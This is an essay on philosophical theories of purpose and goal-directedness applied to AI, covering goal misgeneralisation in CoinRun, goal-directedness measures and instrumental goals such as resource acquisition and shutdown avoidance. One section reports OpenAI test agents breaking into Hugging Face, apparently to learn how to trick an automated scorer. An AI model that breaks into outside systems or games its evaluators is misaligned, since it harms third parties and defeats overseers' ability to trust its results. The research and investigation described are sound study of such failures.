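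Taken literally, Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but inhales the gas and collapses before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is its function. Ruth Millikan's account in *In Defense of Proper Functions* avoids this result because the leak is not a copy of anything. On her account, roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exists because they performed it. Karen Neander's version is more specifically biological. She holds that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of its type. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that theories of this kind need only the right history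 of selection, and nobody has to interpret the organism first.

These theories explain malfunction well. A deformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that did. Its behaviour alone would give no reason to attribute that function to it.

*Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that useful new things seem to have functions before any selection has taken place. One of its examples is a newly invented gadget. Millikan can answer this because she also allows derived proper functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it, so a gadget can get its function from its inventor's plans. The other example is a bacterium with a new trait that helps it survive. A selected-effect theorist has to say that the trait is useful but has no function yet. This is consistent, but it means that the trait's function can begin generations after its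 benefits do.

### A duplicate formed by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact duplicate of him, with no ancestors or designer. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) acknowledges that on selected-effect theories a creature without a history of selection has no biological functions, and therefore no thoughts about anything. It calls this "an arguably bad result".

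The result is easier to accept for the thermostat that lightning made from scrap metal. If one of its wires later snaps, it does not seem absurd to deny that anything has broken. The thermostat acquires a function under Wright's conditions if someone hangs it on a wall and keeps it there because it warms the room.

The duplicate person is a harder case. If an artery in the duplicate's heart became blocked, a doctor would call it heart failure, but a selected-effect theorist has to say that the heart had no function and so could not fail to perform it. The hearts of the duplicate's children would have a function, because they would exist partly as a result of their parent's heart having pumped.

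History makes no difference to what either duplicate does next. The lightning-made thermostat would pass Powers's tests as well as a factory-made one. A purpose in the historical sense explains why a machine exists and what would count as failure, but it does not help someone who already knows the mechanism predict what the machine will do next.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In 1953 Hans Jonas objected that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. He argued that nothing is at stake for a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own errors. An animal must eat to survive, so it has a stake in finding food. A torpedo has no such stake in finding a ship, and hitting one destroys it. Both use feedback, so feedback cannot be what gives the animal its stake.

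In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined Jonas's ideas with the theory of autopoiesis, which describes organisms as systems that produce their own parts. They complained that biologists either avoided teleology or, under the name of teleonomy, reduced it to a "mere methodological fiction". Kant had held that we cannot help viewing organisms as purposive but can never know that they are. Weber and Varela thought biology could now treat the purposes of organisms as real.

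Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave this approach a precise form in 2009. On their organisational theory, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of a system and that organisation produces and maintains the part. They also require the system to have different parts that contribute in different ways. This excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air but has no such division of labour. The heart qualifies because its pumping sustains the lungs and liver, which help sustain the heart. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the rest of the body also sets how fast the heart ought to pump.

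The organisational theory gives a more natural result for the duplicate person, whose organs have functions at once because they sustain one another from the first heartbeat. On the same theory, the thermostat has no purpose of its own, whether a factory or a lightning bolt made it, because warming a room does not repair or rebuild the thermostat.

Many purposes do not help maintain the creature that has them. Many salmon, for example, swim home to spawn and then die. Barandiaran and Rama partly address this problem by looking for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in metabolism. They compare a habit, which grows stronger with repetition and so makes the behaviour more likely, to a riverbed that water deepens and that then carries more water. They think a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, but in a large web of interdependent habits, each can help or harm the rest.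 On this view, an activity can matter to an animal without feeding it. This helps explain play and exploration, but it helps less with the salmon, whose habits end when it dies.

For Barandiaran and Rama, genuinely goal-directed behaviour must meet three requirements. It must begin as an action towards a particular goal, adjust to disturbances or switch strategy along the way, and end in a way that makes sense given the goal, which includes recognising success and giving up coherently. The last requirement distinguishes completing a search for lost keys, by finding them, from interrupting it to take a phone call. But a robot vacuum cleaner seems to meet all three, because it sets out to clean a room, steers around chairs and returns to its dock when it has covered the floor. If it has no goals of its own, that must be because it lacks a self-maintaining web of habits.

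Barandiaran and Rama's main test case is a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but the baby still reaches for A. Selected-effect theorists would look for a mechanism that is failing to do what evolution selected it to do. Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in the baby's present organisation, where goals and patterns of movement are no longer coordinated.

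### Borrowed purposes

If only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own, a machine's purposes must come from people. Philosophers call a system's own purposes intrinsic and purposes that come from people derived or extrinsic. Nahas argues that biologists who explained organisms by analogy with artefacts reversed the order of explanation, because an artefact's function presupposes an agent with goals.

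*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies a similar distinction to AI. For Aristotle, a wooden bed burns because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. Similarly, silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but people impose the end of serving users or maximising reward on an AI system. Different people may impose different ends on the same system during training and deployment, and these ends can conflict.

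Fourie uses this account to explain instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with many final goals. Aristotle used the term hypothetical necessity for what an end requires, as a house requires bricks and beams. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary in this sense, although nobody asked for it. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when training, users' requests and infrastructure combine in unforeseen ways. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs.

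The explanation is plausible, but it does not fully support that conclusion. Hypothetical necessity depends on the end, the time available and the environment, and developers can change all three. Fourie suggests shortening planning horizons, which would remove some of the necessity. The account also describes what follows once people have imposed an end, but training does not always produce a system whose behaviour serves the end its developers intended.

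### Training as selection

Training, rather than a designer's direct choice, sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a reward, a number used in training that need not match any goal of the network's own. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the training of language models as a form of artificial selection. According to the paper, the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss, the number that measures the model's errors in training. If a heart has a function because of the success of earlier hearts, part of a network could also have a function because of its past success in training.

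The analogy between natural selection and training is imperfect because selection works on a population of individuals that reproduce, while training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly. Each adjustment preserves most of the previous network, but it is debatable whether this counts as copying in Millikan's sense. The fact that people choose the reward matters less. Breeders choose which greyhounds reproduce, and few people would conclude that the functions of a greyhound's leg muscles derive only from the breeders' purposes.

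The type of training may matter as well. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains a system on examples of correct outputs. Both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by a test Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output helps bring about, and Butlin concludes that only systems trained this way are agents. Developers usually train today's leading language models in both ways, so these models do not fit neatly into either category.

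Jonas could accept all of this and still deny that a trained network has a stake in anything. Selection may explain what a circuit is for, but the network does not maintain itself by succeeding at its task.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

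In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One proposed way to distinguish this from simple incompetence is to compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed policy. In a test on a small grid, a path that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. When the starting point was moved and a policy got stuck, the probability was about 0.07.

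Two goals, "move right" and "reach the end wall", would explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues tried a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The moves and the estimates therefore point to different goals within the same network, and neither goal is to reach the coin.

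The theories of purpose disagree about this agent:

| Account | The agent's goal | Running past the coin is |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Move right | Success |
| Design | Reach the coin | Failure |
| Selected effects | Reach the coin, or move right | Disputed |
| Self-maintenance | None of its own | Neither |

Selection does not settle whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the coin or to move right, because the two always went together in training. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, in which a toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, which for its ancestors were mostly insects. Millikan thinks the toad's perception is about food, because only food helped those ancestors survive. Neander thinks it is about small, dark, moving things, because the toad's visual system can detect those. Millikan's reasoning implies that the agent's goal was the coin, since moving right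 would have earned nothing without it. Neander's implies that the goal was to move right, since the trained network learned to do that. Millikan's answer better explains why training preserved these weights, while Neander's better predicts what the agent will do when the coin moves.

Perfect feedback would not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained only on correct labels may learn to predict either the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, so the data cannot determine which one the agent learns.

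On the self-maintenance view, the agent has no goal of its own because reaching the coin does not help the agent continue to exist. During training, its habit of moving right did reinforce itself, much like the riverbed, because moving right earned reward. But this is at most a single habit, and it stops reinforcing itself once training ends.

Langosco and colleagues compare the result with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Few people would say that someone who chooses to have no children is mistaken about their own goals. The comparison suggests that a mechanism's goal can differ from the effect for which selection preserved the mechanism, even when that effect explains the goal.

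### How training history changes the goal

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better if the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. Some agents need a larger proportion. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels.

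They also proved why this can happen. If only 1 per cent of levels have cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward on average. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy may therefore produce such a mouse. Their remedy was to train more on levels with high regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so training selects more of those levels. In the cheese game, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels had cheese away from the corner. The method did less well in a game with keys and chests, where regret was hard to estimate, and it cannot select levels that expose the wrong goal if none ever arise.

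If the cheese is away from the corner often enough during training, only reaching the cheese can explain why training kept the agent's weights. For a selected-effect theorist, such training therefore makes the agent's function more definite as well as improving its behaviour.

Earlier goals can also outlast the training that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them again on a second object. They then had 108 agents choose between two objects at a time, in 276 pairings. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects, but a single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90 per cent of cases, which of the two an agent would reach more often. The agents continued to value features of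 their first goal even when the second stage did not reward those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change the final preferences.

Two agents whose most recent training was identical can therefore want different things because their earlier training differed. This is good evidence that history shapes goals, but it does not show that a goal consists in its history. Training affects an agent's later choices only through the weights it produces. If someone arrived at the same weights by chance, the agent would make the same choices, and Brown and Young would measure the same preferences.

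## Purpose as a stance that predicts behaviour

Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices from one score per object, without looking at the agents' weights. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of beliefs and goals on this kind of predictive success. In his view, a system has goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that pursues them.

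### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the energy through the computer's circuits, from its exact physical state to the printed move. Dennett thought this possible in principle but a "pointless and herculean labor". From the design stance, the player would read the program and follow its instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and what the computer knows about the board.

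The easier stances are also riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and only someone using the physical stance can foresee that. An intentional-stance prediction fails if a part breaks or if the program plays badly. Even so, Dennett observed that the best chess programs of the time had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design, whereas an opponent who expected good moves was right often enough to benefit. A person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

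The intentional stance also works for animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go, even if we have never read about maze experiments. We ascribe to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger. If it ran towards the cat, we would probably sooner suppose that it had not seen the cat than doubt that it wanted to live.

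This flexibility risks circularity, because we infer beliefs from behaviour by assuming desires, and desires by assuming beliefs. Dennett accepted the circle but anchored it in what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Selection therefore matters to Dennett for a different reason than it does to Millikan or Neander. It gives us grounds to expect the intentional stance to work on a creature we have never met, but a machine with no such history is also an intentional system if the stance predicts its behaviour.

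### Are the goals fictions?

Dennett thought it misplaced to worry whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs and desires. He called the decision to adopt the intentional stance pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". This makes goals sound like convenient fictions. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) describes Dennett as a self-professed instrumentalist, someone who values ascriptions of belief and desire only as tools for prediction, and quotes an early passage in which he treated these states as "idealized fictions".

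Stich retells an example of Dennett's that shows how little we learn about a system's internal processes by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Ruth is a robot whose internal processes closely match those of a person called Mary. Sally is a robot that produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs, but by a quite different computation. Sally's delays and slips may differ from Mary's, but Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well, so we cannot tell them apart from the intentional stance.

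Two decades after "Intentional Systems", Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that goals and beliefs can be real without being objects inside the system. He compared them to centres of gravity. No special particle sits at an object's centre of gravity, but physicists can calculate with it and get the right answers. Dennett also defined his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thought that beliefs are abstractions that represent something real about behaviour, as centres of gravity do about forces, and called his position "mild realism".

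On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He illustrated this with pictures made by a program that printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white to make five black bars, and then added random noise. Transmitting such a picture exactly by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. With more noise the list of exceptions grows, until stating the rule saves nothing.

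A real saving over listing the dots has to come from a generalisation. One-letter names would work for a few pictures, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would be about as long as the list of dots.

Dennett then applied the criterion to a goal. A universal computer built in Conway's Game of Life, using about ten trillion cells, could run a chess program. An observer who knew Life's rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to compute them all through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who guessed that the cells were playing chess could work out a good move and predict the arrangement of cells that encodes it. This second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play a bad move or stray debris might break the machine, but would do far less work. The second observer would also need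 a key linking arrangements of cells to chess moves. A fair count of the work saved should include the length of that key, though it would matter little over many games.

Dennett gave two reasons why a pattern of this kind is more than a fiction. The first is that people can use it to win bets. Someone who bets on the next dot using a real pattern will beat chance, and someone who bets on what people will do next using ordinary psychology can win too. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". The second reason is that beliefs make a testable difference to what happens. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by there will believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to its readers affects the crowd more than changing its colour. Dennett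 argued that finding a predictive pattern like this amounts to finding a causal power.

### How much depends on the observer

If goals are patterns that help someone predict, they may seem to depend on who is predicting. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. The criterion in "Real Patterns" depends less on who is predicting, because a shorter description of the data exists whether or not anybody has found it.

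But the data may have more than one good short description. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, while Brown uses a complicated one that fails 5 per cent of the time. Both make money, and Jones may make more, because the simple pattern leaves time for more bets. Dennett thought two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could work the same way. Both might predict well for years while disagreeing on particular predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, and each interpreter would treat their own failed predictions as noise. He held that in such a case there need be no deeper fact about which beliefs are really hers, and that the choice of pattern would be "up to the observer".

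Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to physical levels. The objection has some force when two interpretations are equally good. It is weaker for the chess computer, because it is hard to think of another goal that is as simple as checkmate and predicts the moves as well.

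A short description can fit past behaviour and still fail to predict new behaviour. James McAllister notes that Dennett proposed two marks of a real pattern, economy of description and projectability (the pattern carries over to new cases). For the CoinRun agent, "reach the coin" and "move right" were equally economical descriptions of the training runs, but only "move right" was projectable.

### Agents and devices

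*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It calls a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it is optimising. A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that makes up its mechanical description.

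The observer begins by giving the two hypotheses equal odds, works out how probable the observed behaviour is on each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, and so 4²⁴ possible rules. On the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by a shortest route, making mistakes at an unknown rate. The calculation averages over all the rules for the device hypothesis, and over all the goals and mistake rates for the agent hypothesis.

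The table gives the natural logarithm of each probability with its sign reversed, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

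The circling and the wall-following favour a device. The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that only reacted to the next cell would have been very unlikely to get there.

For the random path, Bayes' rule gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, but a blind guess among four moves would score 138.6 over 100 steps, better than either hypothesis. The calculation compares only these two hypotheses, so a high probability for one may mean only that the other is worse.

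In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, where lower is better. The hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, and that of an agent that occasionally changes its goal scored 30.3. Two observers could therefore watch the same path and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they allow the goal to change. The result also depends on the candidate goals, which included only the balloons. A goal of avoiding walls might have explained the wall-following quite well.

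Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the resulting probability subjective. They also show that it depends on how the observer accounts for computation. If the observer considers every possible program and ignores running time, any agent can be redescribed as a device whose description is longer by a fixed amount, the length of a program that works out the agent's best moves. If running time counts against devices but planning time doesn't count against agents, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest an extra penalty for complicated goals to compensate.

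### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour supports the idea that it is pursuing a given goal. The measure follows Dennett in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that the goal helps to predict what the system does. Entropy here measures how random a policy is.

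Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can see which, and moves one way or the other. To calculate its score:

1. Choose a possible decision and a utility function that it might serve. Here the decision is which way to move, and the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for agents that are bad at reaching their goals, and assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.
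3. See how well each of these policies predicts the real mouse, by averaging the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each move the mouse makes. Keep the best score.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses at random.

As a formula, with π for the mouse's real policy and *n* for the number of moves available:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ ln π′(move | observation) − ln(1/*n*) ]

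Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. If there are several decisions, we add their terms.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policies from step 2 all move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, it moves at random, and when β is very large, it almost always gets the cheese. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8. This prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while a random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

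A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable. The best prediction of its move scores ln 1 = 0, so its MEG is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0. MEG measures an amount of evidence, so it can be higher in environments that offer more choices.

The scale of the utility function does not affect the MEG score, because MEG uses whichever β gives the best prediction. If β were fixed at 1, the prediction for the mouse that always gets the cheese would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with utilities twice as large, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. MEG also gives a score of zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, such as changing the weather in the mouse's case.

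#### Perfect failure

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function, with a large negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental. A mouse that can see where the cheese is and still misses it every time is probably avoiding it.

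The defence is reasonable, but it means that a high score for a utility function does not show that the system is pursuing what the function rewards. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random, but they left it out for simplicity.

#### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. 30 per cent of the time, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

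In one experiment, the agent made some proportion of its moves at random. Its MEG for the true reward was 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves, 0.20 with 50 per cent, and nearly zero with 90 per cent. A separate search looked for the utility function over positions that best predicted the agent, without using the true reward. Those scores also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large, since an agent that follows the best policy nine times out of ten seems clearly to be pursuing the reward. A likely reason is that, under MEG, a goal-directed agent should make mistakes less often when they lose it more reward. An agent that makes mistakes at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless detour, so its mistakes count heavily against the idea that it is trying to avoid the cliff.

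The other experiment used optimal agents and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies would succeed, so the scores in the middle column mostly fall. The scores on the right stay high because each agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the designers set. In the top row, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the true reward, so the search probably missed the best one. MacDermott and colleagues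 note that their search gives only a lower bound.

#### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem about instrumental goals. Suppose a mouse wants only to be well fed, and its movements affect this only through whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then score at least as high for getting the cheese as for being well fed. This is because we can give each outcome (cheese or no cheese) a utility equal to how well fed the mouse can expect to be afterwards. Every policy then has the same average utility under either goal, so both goals lead to the same predictions.

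The theorem does not apply if the cheese is poisoned on some days and the mouse knows which. The mouse would then seek the cheese on safe days and avoid it on the others, and an observer could tell that the cheese was only a means. Where the theorem does apply, an observer cannot tell whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake. This helps someone testing for a distant goal, who can look for evidence of the intermediate steps it requires.

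#### What the score leaves open

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule, which they call the device hypothesis. If we model a stone as choosing at each moment whether to go up, down or sideways, and give it a utility function that favours being low, it will get the highest possible MEG score. MEG does not test whether Newton's laws would predict the stone just as well. Dennett considers the intentional stance worth adopting when the other stances are impractical, and the device hypothesis comes closer to capturing that condition.

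The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures, so a system may look aimless because nobody has measured the outcome it is pursuing. Conversely, any deterministic policy gets the top score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this version of the triviality problem by measuring goals over outcomes that exclude the actions themselves. Two nearly identical policies can also score very differently if one early move takes them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under interventions might help separate its true goals from those that only fit its usual behaviour.

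### Attributing a motive to OpenAI's agents

Investigators also attribute goals to AI systems without calculating a score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research tried to establish why. The agents might have been trying to steal the answer keys, find legitimate solutions to their tasks, or learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

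The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they had little reason to steal them. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were unlikely to be searching for legitimate solutions. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and they needed to know how the check worked to get past it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents' behaviour therefore makes sense only given their false belief, much as we would explain a mouse running towards a cat by supposing that it had not seen the cat.

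METR concluded that learning how to trick the scorer seems to have been the more important motive. The investigators had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, so they did not have to infer the motive from behaviour alone. They also found that activity against Hugging Face dropped after the agents found nothing useful about the scorer. This fits the same motive but is weaker evidence, because many of the agents' runs had ended by then.

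## Purpose as an inner state that represents a goal

Other philosophers disagree with Dennett and think successful prediction is only evidence of a goal. On their view, a system has a goal only if it contains a state that represents an outcome and steers the system's behaviour towards it. Such a state can represent something absent, such as the lost keys. The view also implies that two systems could behave identically, as the digital and sealed thermostats do, although only one has a goal.

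### A table of moves and a planner

A maze has nine squares in three rows, with 1, 2 and 3 at the top, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle, and 7, 8 and 9 at the bottom. There are openings between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 5, 5 and 6, 4 and 7, 5 and 8, and 8 and 9, and walls everywhere else. Two programs can each steer a robot to square 3 from anywhere in the maze.

The first program is a table with one move for each square, as in the middle column below. The second is a planner, which stores a map of the openings and the number 3 as its target. Before each move, it searches outwards from the robot's square, checking the squares one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. It then makes the first move on the path it found. From square 7, for example, it finds the path 7, 4, 5, 2, 3 and moves the robot north.

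| Robot's square | Move towards 3 | Move towards 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | east |
| 2 | east | south |
| 3 | stop | west |
| 4 | east | east |
| 5 | north | south |
| 6 | west | west |
| 7 | north | north |
| 8 | north | east |
| 9 | west | stop |

Someone who sees only the robot's moves in this maze cannot tell which program is running. But overwriting the planner's 3 with a 9 makes the robot go to square 9 from wherever it is. This changes five of the nine moves, and nobody has to work out the new ones.

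The table program has no such number to overwrite. The word "stop" beside square 3 doesn't steer the other moves, though it may look like a record of the target. If someone enters "stop" for square 9 and "west" for square 3, and leaves the rest alone, a robot that starts at 7 will still travel to 3 and then shuttle between 3 and 2 forever. To send it to 9 from every square, a programmer has to replace all five moves.

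Moving a prize from square 3 to square 9 would not redirect the robot under either program, because neither senses the prize. So the CoinRun agent's run past the moved coin did not by itself show whether the agent contained a state that represented some other goal, or only habits that led it to the right.

A program can also store a target without searching for a path to it. It could use a larger table that lists a move for each of the 81 combinations of square and target, and look up the move for whichever target is stored. Changing the stored target from 3 to 9 would then redirect the robot, as it does with the planner. But if a builder makes an opening between 3 and 6 and adds it to the planner's map, the planner moves the robot from 6 straight up to 3, while the larger table still sends it through 5 and 2.

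### Block's list of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses a far bigger table to argue against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so in principle a huge team could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine could then find a conversation in the list that begins with what the interrogator has typed, print the next sentence, and repeat this at each turn. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

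Nobody could build this machine, because even if the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could go 10³⁰ ways. In practice, then, good conversation is strong evidence that a system uses something better than a list. But Block was asking what intelligence is, not how we detect it, so his argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

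Block also denied that his argument was prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He allowed that Martians who processed information quite differently from us could still be intelligent, and ruled out only certain kinds of process, such as one that merely echoes somebody else's thinking. He compared his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other.

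The argument applies less well to goals. If a programmer worked out every move in the maze table, we can say that the goal of reaching square 3 was the programmer's. But reinforcement learning can fill in such a table by trial and error, and that table does not reproduce anyone's plan. To deny that it has a goal, we have to argue that looking up moves is too simple a process, and Block admitted that he could not say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires.

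### Beliefs and desires as causes

Andrew Woodfield's book *Teleology* (1976) gave a unified account of how we describe the purposes of people, animals and machines. In a review, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) note that he suggested replacing the term "final cause" with "purpose". Woodfield distinguished externalist theories, which identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form, from internalist theories like his own, which appeal to processes inside the system. On his account, roughly, people search a coat in order to find their keys if they do so because they want the keys and believe that searching will help to find them. The planner's map plays part of the role of beliefs, and its stored target plays part of the role of a desire.

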